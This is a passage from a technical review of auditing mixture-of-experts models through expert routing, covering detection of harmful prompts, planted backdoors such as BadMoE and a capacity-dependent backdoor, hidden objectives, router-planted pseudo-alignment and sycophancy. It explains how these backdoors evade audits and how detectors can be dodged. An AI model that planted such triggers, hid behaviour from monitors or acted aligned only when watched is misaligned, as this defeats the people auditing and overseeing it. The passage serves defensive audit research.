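The refusal prefix had little effect, while switching from coding to translation changed most of the top experts. But coding and translation are very different tasks, and switching between closer subjects, such as chemistry and cooking, might change far fewer.

Comparing the harmful and harmless rewrites is the most direct test of an input audit, and it shows the smallest divergence in routing, about 43% of that between random harmful prompts. Some of this divergence must come from the changed words, but measuring how much would require a second harmless rewrite. The paper lists only seven pairs, and not all are closely matched. One replaces deceiving an employer with finding a good job, which changes the subject as well as the intent.

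Seven pairs are also too few to identify an expert that responds to harm. Even if harm had no effect, an expert's share would have a 1 in 128 chance of rising in all seven pairs. About 48 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B would therefore do so by chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that routing depends mainly on topic, and their results support this. Harmful intent may still be detectable, since a small shift can be useful if it is consistent. Suppose harmful intent raises one expert's share by two percentage points in every pair of harmful and harmless prompts, while the share varies between topics with a standard deviation of ten points. Comparing the pairs would easily reveal this effect. In deployment, however, there is no matching harmless prompt to compare against, and this expert's share alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.56, assuming a normal distribution.

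A linear probe might do better by combining experts in a way that cancels out much of the variation between topics. The three experiments are strong evidence against flagging prompts merely because their routing is far from the average, but weaker evidence against a trained probe. Someone would need to train such a probe on hundreds of matched pairs and test it on new topics to find out.

### Anomalous events in video

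The strongest detection scores for routing come from video. In *RoMod*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an MoE model that accepts images and text, to find events such as fights, explosions and traffic accidents. They left the model's weights unchanged, divided each video into clips of 24 frames and recorded which of the 256 experts in each of 40 layers were active. Their simplest detector uses the number of times one expert is active in a clip as the anomaly score.

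On XD-Violence, a collection of violent and ordinary videos, the best single expert reached an AUROC of 0.916 and an average precision of 0.774. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Guessing would score 0.242 on this dataset, while the model's written answer scored 0.714 and a probe on a hidden layer scored 0.829.

Huang and colleagues used the test videos to pick the best expert from 10,240 combinations of layer and expert. Its score of 0.916 is therefore somewhat too high as a forecast for new video, although chance alone would hardly produce a score that high on more than 97,000 clips. They also tried the 20 best experts from XD-Violence on two other datasets. The best of the 20 reached an AUROC of 0.837 on UCF-Crime, which contains surveillance footage, and 0.712 on UBnormal, which contains synthetic scenes. These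 scores are also the best of several attempts.

Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers without any information about neighbouring clips. They got the training labels by applying an automatic procedure to 5% of the training videos.

| Input to the classifier | XD-Violence, average precision | UCF-Crime, AUROC | UBnormal, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state from one layer | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.724 |
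| Routing from all 40 layers | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.743 |
| Both, placed side by side | 0.886 | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Hidden state rescaled by routing | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.779 |

Routing did better than the hidden state on all three datasets, but the routing data came from 40 layers and the hidden state from only one. In Wang, Fayyaz and Peng's study of mathematical reasoning, hidden states and router logits performed equally well when both came from the same nine layers. A fair test here would also use hidden states from several layers.

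Giving the classifier both routing and the hidden state, side by side, barely improved on routing alone. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier relying on routing as a shortcut, when routing also reflects the scene and the recording conditions. They instead let routing only strengthen or weaken values already in the hidden state. Their full system, which adds a network that tracks events over time, reached an AUROC of 0.973 on XD-Violence.

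In a knockout test, they checked whether the model itself relies on these experts. They prevented the router from selecting the experts with the strongest preference for anomalous clips in 20 consecutive layers, then scored the model's own verdict. Blocking one expert per layer lowered average precision from 0.714 to 0.699. Blocking 20 per layer, about 8% of the experts in those layers, lowered it to 0.641 and reduced AUROC from 0.856 to 0.769. Blocking 20 other experts per layer at random lowered average precision by only 0.019 and AUROC by only 0.017.

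The preferred experts clearly contribute to the verdict, but the comparison with the control may overstate their importance. The control blocked the same number of experts but didn't match how often the router used them, and blocking a frequently used expert removes more of the model's normal computation than blocking a rarely used one. The model also kept most of its ability to recognise anomalies, so other experts and other parts of the network must carry much of the same information.

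Video anomalies look different from ordinary scenes, and one would expect routing to follow visible content. The success of *RoMod* is therefore compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose matched prompts differ mainly in intent. Routing also differed between kinds of anomaly, with an average divergence of 0.048 nats between six event types and a maximum of 0.084 between explosions and fights. Huang and colleagues tested these differences by shuffling labels between individual clips. Clips from one video resemble each other, so shuffling whole videos would have been a stricter test.

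### Gate confidence and entropy for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection might suit routing better, because a change of subject is often what the auditor wants to find. A common idea is that a router should spread its weight more evenly across experts when an input is unlike its training data. The detector then uses one minus the largest gate weight, or the routing entropy, as its score. In a model with top-k routing, the auditor should calculate both from the softmax over all experts, because if the router selects only one expert and rescales its weight, that weight is always 1.

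*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) included gate confidence as a baseline in a study of small image classifiers. Ray trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, then tested whether they could detect images from outside it. The MoE version had five experts, and its gate gave every expert some weight.

The largest gate weight was poor at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.72 for photographs of house numbers, 0.64 for objects from classes absent from CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for random noise, an average of 0.70. Ray also tested a standard network without experts, using its confidence in the predicted class, and got 0.86, 0.83 and 0.91, an average of 0.87. The best method in the study, which measures distances between image features and also trains on some unfamiliar images, averaged 0.95.

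The MoE network was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the standard one (88.4% against 87.1%), so poor classification does not explain the gap. But the comparison involves two different networks. Scoring the MoE network's own confidence in its predicted class would have shown more directly what the gate lacks. One gate with five experts is also far simpler than dozens of routers with 128 experts each.

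A gate's confidence may not show whether an input is familiar, because training teaches the gate to divide work between experts and does not require it to recognise inputs outside the training data. An unfamiliar input can fall well within the region the gate assigns to one expert, and that expert then receives a very high weight. For example, if two experts have logits of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. An input pointing in the same direction but three times as long would have logits of 6 and 3, and the first weight would rise to 0.95. Language models usually rescale a token's representation before it reaches the router, which limits the effect of length but not of direction.

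Another problem with using routing entropy to detect unusual inputs is that it varies with language. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that entropy falls from early to late layers in all the languages tested, but much faster in languages other than English. It suggests this is probably because a small set of experts handles non-English text near the end of the network, while English uses a broader pool. A detector that treats high entropy as a sign of unfamiliarity could therefore rate non-English text as more familiar than English, even in a model trained mainly on English.

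Entropy also varies with the type of linguistic material. In *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), test items on grammar had the lowest entropy in every layer examined, and items on syntax had the highest or joint highest. Both findings make a closely matched baseline especially important for entropy.

In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) looked for a signal that detects unfamiliar inputs better than entropy does in Granite-MoE, a language model. They treated questions from OpenBookQA, a science test, as familiar, those from another science test as a near change, and medical and legal questions as a far change. They modified some of the model's routers to estimate the uncertainty in their logits. One version runs the router several times with random variation and measures how much the logits change. Li and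 Wicker report that their method improves detection of unfamiliar questions. However, an auditor cannot calculate these signals from an ordinary routing trace, because an unmodified router produces one fixed set of logits for each token.

### What a routing detector would have to beat

No 2026 paper appears to present a detector that uses routing to find harmful text and report either its false-positive rate or a comparison with a hidden-state probe. *RoMod* makes such a comparison for video. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts existing jailbreak detectors into five families, which use hidden features, gradients, output scores, altered copies of the prompt or a separate language model as a judge. Routing is not among them. Language models may use router uncertainty for quite different purposes. For example, *Modular Bayesian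 Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that uses router entropy to adjust the activation of experts.

Detectors that use other internal signals already set a high standard for routing to match. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks the trend of an entropy measure, unrelated to routing entropy, at an intermediate layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, its best measure averaged an AUROC of 0.941 over six pairs of datasets. But the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair came from different collections, so topic and style may account for part of the score. For harmful prompts, the trend fell in Llama and Qwen3 but rose in Gemma, so an auditor would need labelled examples to know which direction to look for.

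*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests a method that checks each layer's output for signs of a jailbreak and bypasses the layers where the signs are strong. At a fixed threshold, the method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts undisturbed, a false-positive rate of 6%. With only 100 harmless prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 13%.

The manifold study found that detectors that monitor a fixed layer are fragile against prompts designed to evade them, because the signs of harm can move to unmonitored layers. A detector that uses a few chosen experts may have the same weakness. The auditor should repeat the matched-pair test with prompts written by someone who knows how the detector works.

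Routing records are smaller than hidden states, but this is not much of an advantage on live traffic, because a hidden-state probe can run while the model processes a prompt, and only its score needs to be stored. The smaller size matters more when an auditor wants to search old traffic with a new detector. To allow such searches, the operator can store router logits instead of hidden states and rerun the model on prompts that look suspicious.

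## Checking a model for backdoors

Screening prompts makes sense only if the model that processes them is sound. A company cannot assume this when it gets its copy of an open model from a third party.

In *BADMOE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three open MoE language models (Mixtral-8x7B, OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B) and measured how much of the tampering an auditor could see. They assume the attacker is a supplier who republishes an altered copy of the original model. A two-token trigger makes the model give a fixed label to a text, begin its answer with an insult or refuse a request, depending on the backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour. In the revised version of the paper, it exceeds 98% in 14 of 18 combinations of model and task. The lowest figure is 61.6%, for classifying emotions in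 tweets with Mixtral.

Ordinary testing would not reveal these backdoors. Without the trigger, the backdoored models were about as accurate as models with the same fine-tuning but no backdoor. Wang, Pang and colleagues also tested the models on 2,464 texts without the trigger, including chat, computer code, long documents and text in 15 languages. DeepSeek-MoE produced the planted insult once, and the other two models never produced it.

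### Why a backdoor might show in routing

The BadMoE attack alters two experts in one layer. The attacker picks experts that the router seldom selects on the target task, so that the changes do little damage to ordinary answers. These experts must become active when the trigger appears, and an auditor might hope to see that in the routing.

Wang, Pang and colleagues derive a limit on what the altered experts can do directly. Take one token at one layer and hold the router's decision fixed. Let *m* be the total gate weight of the altered experts that the router selected. Let *D* be the largest change in any of their outputs, measured as the length of the difference between the new output vector and the old one. The change in the layer's output *y* is then at most the product of the two:

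‖Δ*y*‖ ≤ *m* × *D*

In the four-expert example, expert 2 had a gate weight of 0.27. If an attacker changed its output from (0, 2) to (3, 2), a shift of length 3, the layer's output would move by 0.27 × 3, or 0.81. The same tampering would have no direct effect on a token that went to experts 1 and 3.

Because the limit has two factors, a trigger can either send more weight to the altered experts or make those experts produce a very different output. A routing trace would show only the first change. A high gate weight permits a large effect but doesn't guarantee one. The limit also covers only the direct effect. BadMoE also alters the attention parts of the model, which changes the token representations that the router and the experts receive.

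### What the trigger does to routing

In the tampered models, the router reliably sends trigger tokens to the target experts. Wang, Pang and colleagues counted a prompt as a hit if the router sent at least one trigger token to at least one of the two target experts. All 600 news prompts and all 200 sentiment prompts per model were hits. This standard is lenient, especially for Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer. A router that picked experts at random would get a hit on about 71% of prompts in Mixtral, 42% in OLMoE and 33% in DeepSeek-MoE.

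The models already routed the trigger this way before the attacker altered the experts. The only exceptions were seven of the 600 news prompts in DeepSeek-MoE. BadMoE doesn't change the router's parameters and uses a trigger that suits the existing router. Even an auditor who knew the trigger would therefore find that the tampered and original models route it almost identically.

The trigger changes routing only slightly over a whole prompt. Wang, Pang and colleagues compared 500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger. They averaged each expert's gate probability (its softmax value before selection) over all the tokens in the prompt, and recorded how often the router selected each target expert and how large that expert's output was.

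| Measure at the altered layer | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate probability of the target pair, without trigger | 24.27% | 1.92% | 2.49% |
| Gate probability of the target pair, with trigger | 24.77% | 2.21% | 2.86% |
| Rise, in percentage points (before rounding) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Selection frequency of the more affected expert | 19.58% → 22.82% | 1.87% → 7.80% | 2.98% → 7.56% |
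| Output size of that expert when selected | 0.66 → 1.31 | 0.12 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 4.57 |
| Target pair's share of the selected experts' weighted output | 24.42% → 27.06% | 0.53% → 4.17% | 0.81% → 3.25% |

A list of selected experts shows the trigger more clearly than average gate probability does, because an expert can enter the top eight of 64 with a small probability. In OLMoE, the more affected expert's selection frequency quadrupled, while the pair's gate probability rose by less than a sixth. The rise in selection frequency depends on the length of the prompt. Two trigger tokens in a prompt of 34 tokens would account for nearly all of the increase in OLMoE, but in a prompt of 1,000 tokens they would add only 0.2 percentage points.

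In Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, the trigger changed the size of the target experts' outputs more than it changed how often the router selected them. One target expert's output in DeepSeek-MoE became about 15 times as large when the trigger was present. Mixtral's router already selected the two target experts for 19.6% and 22.4% of ordinary tokens, compared with an average of 25% across all eight experts, and it selected the second slightly less often when the trigger was present.

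Wang, Pang and colleagues also tested whether a user could spot the target experts from usage counts. Even with the trigger in all 800 film-review sentences, the target experts stayed below the median usage for experts in the layer. However, this test compared experts with one another, and an auditor who knew each expert's usual frequency might notice a fourfold rise. Detection would be harder in real traffic, which would seldom contain the trigger. If 1% of prompts contained it, the OLMoE expert's frequency would rise only from 1.87% to 1.93%.

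### Routing as cause and as symptom

The small shift in routing does not show whether the backdoor depends on the target experts, so Wang, Pang and colleagues tested this with 200 triggered prompts per model. Without any intervention, the backdoor worked 196 times in Mixtral, 198 times in OLMoE and 199 times in DeepSeek-MoE. When the researchers restored the two target experts' original weights, it did not work once in any model. Setting the two experts' outputs to zero had the same result. Doing either to two other experts left the success rate almost unchanged.

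They then tried the reverse on ordinary prompts, forcing the router to select the target experts at the positions where the trigger would have been. None of the 200 prompts produced the planted answer in any model.

The backdoor therefore depends on the altered experts, but it activates only when they receive a token representation that carries the trigger. So an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot find the backdoor by switching on rarely used experts one by one and watching for strange answers.

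The experiments also don't show that the *rise* in routing is necessary for the backdoor to work. Restoring or silencing an expert removes everything it contributes, including what it would contribute at its usual level of use. A more precise test would leave the altered experts in place and hold their gate weights at the level they have without the trigger. In Mixtral, where the pair already receives about a quarter of the gate probability, the backdoor might well still work under those conditions.

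A further experiment by Wang, Pang and colleagues supports this suspicion. They repeated the attack using the *most* used experts in the layer. For the planted insult, the ASR was 84.5% in Mixtral and 94.7% in OLMoE. For news classification, it was 100% in Mixtral and 97.2% in OLMoE. The attack was more reliable with rarely used experts in three of these four cases, but it worked without them. An altered expert that the router already selects for many tokens needs little or no extra routing, so an auditor who looks only for rarely used experts that suddenly become active would miss such a backdoor.

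### Two audits of BadMoE

Wang, Pang and colleagues tried a checkpoint audit and an input audit on a Mixtral model with a backdoor in news classification. The checkpoint audit had to distinguish the backdoored model from one in which the same parts had been harmlessly fine-tuned on the same data. The input audit had to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it as the backdoored model processed them.

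Both audits required a trusted copy of the original model, because each signal measures how much the suspect model differs from it. The three signals were the divergence between the two models' routing probabilities, the change in how often each expert entered the top *k*, and the change in expert-output norm (the length of an expert's output vector). The researchers set a threshold using 100 ordinary prompts, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate, then tested on 200 others.

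| Audit and signal | AUROC | Detection rate | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: routing divergence | 0.427 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Checkpoint: change in selections | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Checkpoint: expert-output norm | 0.883 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| Checkpoint: all three combined | 0.729 | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| Input: all three combined | 0.576 | 9.0% | 5.0% |

The detection rate is the share of "probes" that the audit caught. The paper does not define a probe, but every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which fits a test on 200 prompts. A probe is therefore probably one ordinary prompt, run through the suspect model and the trusted copy. If so, 55.0% is the share of prompts on which one tampered model looked suspicious, not the share of tampered models that the audit would catch.

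The routing signals did no better than guessing at the checkpoint audit, as one would expect when the attacker leaves the router alone and the auditor has only prompts without the trigger. Routing divergence scored below 0.5 because routing changed slightly more under harmless fine-tuning than under the attack. Adding the two routing signals to the output norm made the audit worse. An operator who stores routing traces but not the size of expert outputs would therefore lack the more informative signal for this audit.

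With the trusted copy, Wang, Pang and colleagues could also see which experts had changed. The two altered experts ranked highest by both change in weights and change in output norm. But the size of the change did not distinguish the attack from harmless fine-tuning, which moved the same experts' weights by about as much. The attack produced the larger change in only three of six settings.

The choice of comparison made this part of the audit harder than it might be in practice, because few developers would fine-tune exactly two experts in one layer. An auditor who found that pattern would have good reason to ask the supplier for an explanation. An attacker could avoid the question by altering every expert in the layer, and in a separate experiment that version of the attack still had an ASR of 96.3% in Mixtral and 99.8% in OLMoE. A supplier who trained only the router to follow a conditional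 goal would instead leave changes in the router and none in the experts.

If the supplier claims that the copy is identical to the original, the auditor can compare their checksums, which are short codes calculated from the files, and reject the copy if the checksums differ. A statistical audit is useful only when the supplier admits to changing the model and the auditor has to judge the change.

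### Judging a single prompt

The input audit was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.576. It caught 9% of the triggered prompts and flagged 5% of the ordinary ones. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about one flagged prompt in 560 would contain it.

Detectors that do not rely on routing can do much better on some backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several of them on language models backdoored with a simple trigger. Once the models had learned the backdoor well, the paper's own method and the methods that use hidden states all scored an AUROC above 0.94. The models and triggers differ from those in BadMoE, so the better results may partly reflect an easier task.

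BadMoE is easier to see in the hidden states. In Mixtral, prompts with and without the trigger formed visibly separate groups just after the altered layer and stayed separate through the later layers. But a clustering rule for detecting the attack from this separation failed when 1% to 5% of the prompts in a stream contained the trigger, and became reliable only at 10% or more. An attacker who uses the trigger sparingly would stay well below that level. Routers in later layers also receive the shifted hidden states, so an auditor who uses routing should record it in the layers after a suspected change as well as in the altered layer.

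### How many alarms would be real

Suppose the best checkpoint signal kept its 55% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate when applied to whole checkpoints, and one republished checkpoint in 1,000 had a backdoor. Among 100,000 republished checkpoints, 100 would have backdoors, and the audit would catch 55 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,900, or 999. Only 55 of the 1,054 flagged checkpoints, about 5%, would have backdoors.

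The meaning of an audit result depends heavily on how many of the supplier's checkpoints have backdoors. If one in ten had a backdoor, 86% of alarms would be real. A pass is weaker evidence than an alarm because the audit misses 45% of tampered models. If one checkpoint in 1,000 had a backdoor, passing the audit would lower the chance of a backdoor from 0.10% to about 0.05%.

An audit can still be useful if only 5% of its alarms are real. A company that installs a few models a year could investigate every alarm, but a public repository with hundreds of thousands of uploads would have too many to investigate.

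These rates may be too pessimistic for whole checkpoints, since an auditor can run hundreds of prompts through each one. If a tampered model exceeds the threshold on 55% of prompts and a harmless one on 1%, 200 prompts are more than enough to tell them apart. But harmless models also differ from one another. Fine-tuning for a new language, for example, might change expert outputs far more than the matched fine-tuning did, and the model would then exceed the threshold on most prompts without having a backdoor. Running more prompts does not solve this problem. As with prompts, it takes about 300 harmless cases without an alarm to support a false-positive rate of 1%, but here each case is a whole fine-tuned model.

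### BadSwitch and the idea of a fixed path

If a trigger always sent tokens through the same experts, an auditor could look for that path. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a backdoor called BadSwitch that appears to have this property. The paper reports attack success rates of 90% to 100% on two text-classification tasks in three mixture-of-experts models.

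The path is fixed because BadSwitch lets the router choose only from a small set of experts in each layer when a prompt contains the trigger. For any other prompt, the router can choose from all of them. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients, the signals that adjust weights in training, became stable faster for prompts with the trigger than for ordinary ones. This is their evidence that certain experts respond consistently to the trigger, but it does not establish that an unrestricted router would send the trigger along a stable path when the model is in use.

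Wang, Pang and colleagues point out that BadSwitch needs control over routing at inference, when the model answers prompts. A supplier who hands over only a file of weights does not have this control. They therefore reran BadSwitch with ordinary routing, and its ASR fell to between 0% and 15.7% across three models and six tasks. For sentiment classification with DeepSeek-MoE, which both papers tested, Zhao and colleagues report an ASR of 100%, while the rerun gave 9.3%.

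The rerun is not conclusive, because the researchers who ran it were presenting a competing attack and had to adapt the method to their setting. One result from Zhao and colleagues also fits poorly with the rerun. They varied the number of permitted experts in Switch Transformer, a model with eight experts per layer. The ASR was 90.4% with three permitted experts and still 87.0% with all eight, which is no restriction. In that model, most of the backdoor's success seems not to have depended on a special path.

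An auditor should not expect a planted trigger to leave a recognisable route through the network. A simpler check, suggested by BadSwitch, is to read any routing code that comes with the model, or to run the weights on standard serving software without that code.

### A backdoor that depends on the capacity setting

When an auditor checks for backdoors, a model's settings can matter as much as its code. In *Capacity Overflow* (August 2026), Zou, Zheng and colleagues built a backdoor for image classifiers that disappears under the conditions in which auditors usually test. They planted it in two MoE models, V-MoE and Swin-MoE, using two image datasets, one of everyday objects and one of traffic signs.

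In the tampered model, an early MoE layer contains the backdoor, which pushes any image with a small bright patch towards the attacker's chosen label. A deeper MoE layer contains what Zou and colleagues call a neutraliser, which cancels that push. As long as the experts in the deeper layer have room for all their tokens, the model behaves normally even if the patch is present. When those experts are full and drop tokens, the neutraliser fails and the backdoor takes effect.

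The attack success rate was between 3.1% and 8.9% at batch sizes of 32 or less, and between 76.1% and 87.0% at a batch size of 128. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. Zou and colleagues then applied four established backdoor tests to small batches with ample capacity, and none identified the planted behaviour. One test raised an alarm on both traffic-sign models, but for the wrong label. Zou and colleagues count this as a false positive, although an auditor who saw the alarm might still have rejected the model.

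The attack depends on the slack factor and the order in which tokens are dropped, not on batch size itself. An expert's capacity normally grows with the batch, so a larger batch does not by itself leave less room per token. The attacker supplies a configuration that lowers the slack factor from about 0.8 for small batches to about 0.3 for large ones and drops the most important tokens first. With a slack factor of 0.3 and this dropping order, the attack success rate on everyday objects was the same at batch sizes of 64 and 128 (87.0% for V-MoE and 83.6% for Swin-MoE). It fell to 69.4% and 42.0% with the ordinary dropping order, and to 2.7% and 1.1% with the ordinary order and a slack factor of 1.05.

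An operator can therefore remove most of the danger by choosing the slack factor and the dropping order instead of accepting the supplier's. Dropless serving should have the same effect, since the neutraliser then receives all its tokens. Zou and colleagues recommend that auditors test a model at various batch sizes and capacity limits, including some that force it to drop tokens. A routing trace might not show the problem, because the router can select the same experts whether or not they have room, so the record should also state which tokens each expert dropped.

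Zou and colleagues leave language models for future work. Where processing capacity is tight, a supplier could also plant a trigger that overloads one processor and slows the service without changing any answers.

### Defences and their cost to ordinary performance

An operator who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might try to disable one anyway. Wang, Pang and colleagues first tested general-purpose defences on Mixtral with the planted insult, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in that run. Further training on clean data lowered the ASR only to 98.5%, and storing the weights at lower precision lowered it only to 99.0%. A filter that deletes words making a prompt less fluent lowered it to 96.0%, although the same filter cut the ASR of a conventional rare-word trigger from 97.5% to 36.5%. The most effective of these defences, a form of retraining called CROW, lowered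 the ASR to 81.5% but also reduced the helpfulness of ordinary answers from 5.89 to 5.31 on a ten-point scale.

They also tried BAIT, a scanner that looks for signs of a planted answer and flags any model that scores above 0.9. All the backdoored models scored between 0.75 and 0.83, so it flagged none of them. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the clean version of OLMoE scored higher than the backdoored one on all three tasks.

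Since BadMoE uses experts that the router seldom selects, two further defences target those experts. Neither requires a trusted copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. One removes rarely used experts from every layer. The other masks the least-used experts (two of eight in Mixtral, eight of 64 in OLMoE). Wang, Pang and colleagues then measured helpfulness, the quality of dialogue summaries and accuracy in sorting products into categories. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference.

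| Model and defence | ASR | Helpfulness (1–10) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, no defence | 100.0% | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.83% |
| Mixtral, experts removed | 0.0% | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.33% |
| Mixtral, experts masked | 18.0% | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.33% |
| OLMoE, no defence | 100.0% | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.00% |
| OLMoE, experts removed | 0.0% | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.00% |
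| OLMoE, experts masked | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.00% |

Removing experts stopped the backdoor but severely damaged the model. The defence removed every expert used less often than average, which meant a selection frequency below 25% in Mixtral (where the router selects two of eight experts) or 12.5% in OLMoE (eight of 64). A lower cut-off might have done much less harm.

Masking was a better compromise, but Mixtral still lost 18.5 percentage points in product classification, and OLMoE lost almost a third of its summary score. Wang, Pang and colleagues conclude that masking suits models with many experts, and that Mixtral suffers more because each masked expert affects a larger share of its routing decisions. The attack success rates support this, but OLMoE lost more than Mixtral in both helpfulness and summaries.

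Both defences also depend on which prompts the operator uses to measure how often each expert is used. In one version of the attack on OLMoE, the altered experts ranked 55th and 35th of 64 on general instructions but first and second on dialogue summaries. An operator who counted usage on summaries would have kept both, leaving a backdoor that worked on 499 of 500 triggered prompts. A count based on English prompts could also wrongly mark as disposable the experts that another language depends on, such as the Swahili experts that Chen and colleagues masked. Neither defence offers much protection if the attacker alters the most used experts, because the operator could not remove those without damaging the model.

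Restoring the altered experts from a trusted copy is more precise. It stopped the backdoor on all 200 triggered prompts in each model, and comparing the model's weights with the copy's shows which experts to restore. The operator would lose any useful training those experts had received since the copy was made. An operator who does not need the supplier's changes can skip the repair and run the trusted copy.

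## Checking for hidden objectives and harmful fine-tuning

A backdoor such as BadMoE's has a fixed trigger and a planted answer, so the researchers who built it could count how often the trigger produced the answer. A hidden objective is a goal or policy that a model follows under some conditions and that ordinary testing does not show. The condition may be a situation, such as a user who seems inexperienced or signs that nobody is checking the work, instead of a string of words. The behaviour may be a slight bias in advice, where each answer looks reasonable by itself. A model might also learn to write whatever it expects to be rewarded in training, and do the same on subjects that the training never covered.

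The auditor therefore knows neither the condition nor the behaviour, so a scanner that looks for one planted answer has no fixed answer to search for. A clean baseline is also harder to collect, because a hidden objective might influence one answer in 20, whereas a trigger made of two rare tokens hardly ever occurs in ordinary traffic.

### What would have to be true for routing to reveal an objective

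Routing can reveal a hidden objective only if three premises hold. First, the objective must cause the model to perform some computation that it would not perform on the same prompt without the objective. This is plausible if the model has to recognise a condition before it acts. It is less plausible for a bias that affects all of the model's advice, because the model then has no unbiased state for comparison. Even a clear change in behaviour can have little effect on routing. Zhang and colleagues found that routing differed little between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same prompt.

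Second, the distinct computation must sit in distinct experts, so that the router selects different experts or weights them differently. The computation could instead happen in the attention layers, a shared expert, or an expert that the router would have selected anyway. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) offers some evidence about a tendency that nobody planted, sycophancy, which means giving way to a user's stated belief. It compared five ways of removing sycophancy from three open MoE models. Changing the routing reduced sycophancy but also reduced general ability, while two methods that intervene conditionally removed most of the sycophancy without lowering scores on mathematics problems. The loss of general ability suggests that the experts involved in sycophancy also do ordinary work, which would make their activity a poor warning sign.

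Third, the test inputs must trigger the objective. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers it, an auditor who runs 5,000 prompts has a 39% chance of including at least one. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. The auditor must then pick out the few relevant prompts, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 300 others.

A clean routing trace is weak evidence of a clean model, since the failure of any one premise is enough to produce it.

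### A behaviour planted through the router

The closest direct test is *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. It starts from the concern, called mesa-optimisation, that training may produce a model that has its own objective, appears aligned when monitored and behaves differently on other inputs.

Researchers froze the experts of OLMoE-1B-7B and fine-tuned only its routers on contaminated data, to make inputs with a trigger produce a target behaviour. They repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. The tampered model showed the target behaviour on about 99.8% of triggered inputs, and its accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same.

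They then masked the trigger-associated expert at every MoE layer, and the rate of target behaviour fell from about 0.998 to about 0.23. Masking matched experts as a placebo barely changed the rate. They traced most of the effect to the same expert in layer 2, both when they masked one layer at a time and when they intervened on the experts' outputs.

How much of the planted behaviour survived the masking depends on how often an untampered model gives the target answer. If the target were one of four equally likely labels, 0.23 would be no better than chance, but if it were a sentence the model normally never writes, almost a quarter of the attack would still be working.

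The most informative result for detection is that the trigger already took the same characteristic route in the uncontaminated control model, where the route did not determine the output. An auditor who compared the experts selected for the trigger before and after the tampering might therefore notice very little. The experts were frozen, so the tampering must have acted through gate weights or through selections elsewhere in the network. A record of router logits at every layer would be more likely to show this than a list of the most-used experts.

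The researchers planted this behaviour; the model did not form it as a goal. The paper calls the set-up an analogue of mesa-optimisation, based on routing and not on "autonomous learned optimization". The design also guarantees the second premise, because training that changes only the routers can add new behaviour only through routing. A goal that emerged in ordinary training could involve every part of the model. The researchers also needed to know the trigger to find the enriched expert. Their result shows that routing can carry a conditional behaviour in one small model, but it does not measure an auditor's chance of finding such a behaviour. An auditor with a trusted copy of the model could catch this tampering more easily by comparing the weights.

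### Safety routing drift

Fine-tuning can make a model dangerous without any trigger. In harmful fine-tuning, someone mixes harmful examples into the data used to adapt a model, and the model stops refusing requests it used to refuse. *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects routing and proposed a defence called SafeMoE.

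Their measure, safety routing drift, compares the fine-tuned model with the original aligned model on the same harmful prompt. If *p* is the original model's softmax over all experts and *q* is the fine-tuned model's, the drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

drift = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

If a layer's routing weights move from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), the drift is 0.046 nats but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.012, so the two scales are not interchangeable. Drift has no upper limit, and changes count most for the experts the original model favoured. Kim and colleagues calculated drift at the last token of each prompt.

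Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways. The benign version used 5,500 general instructions, and the harmful version used 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples. In both versions, routing drift grew as training continued and the models gave more unsafe answers, but the harmful version had the larger effect on both. In OLMoE, the drift was much larger in the upper layers than in the lower ones. Kim and colleagues present the size of the drift in charts and give no typical values that an auditor could use as a threshold.

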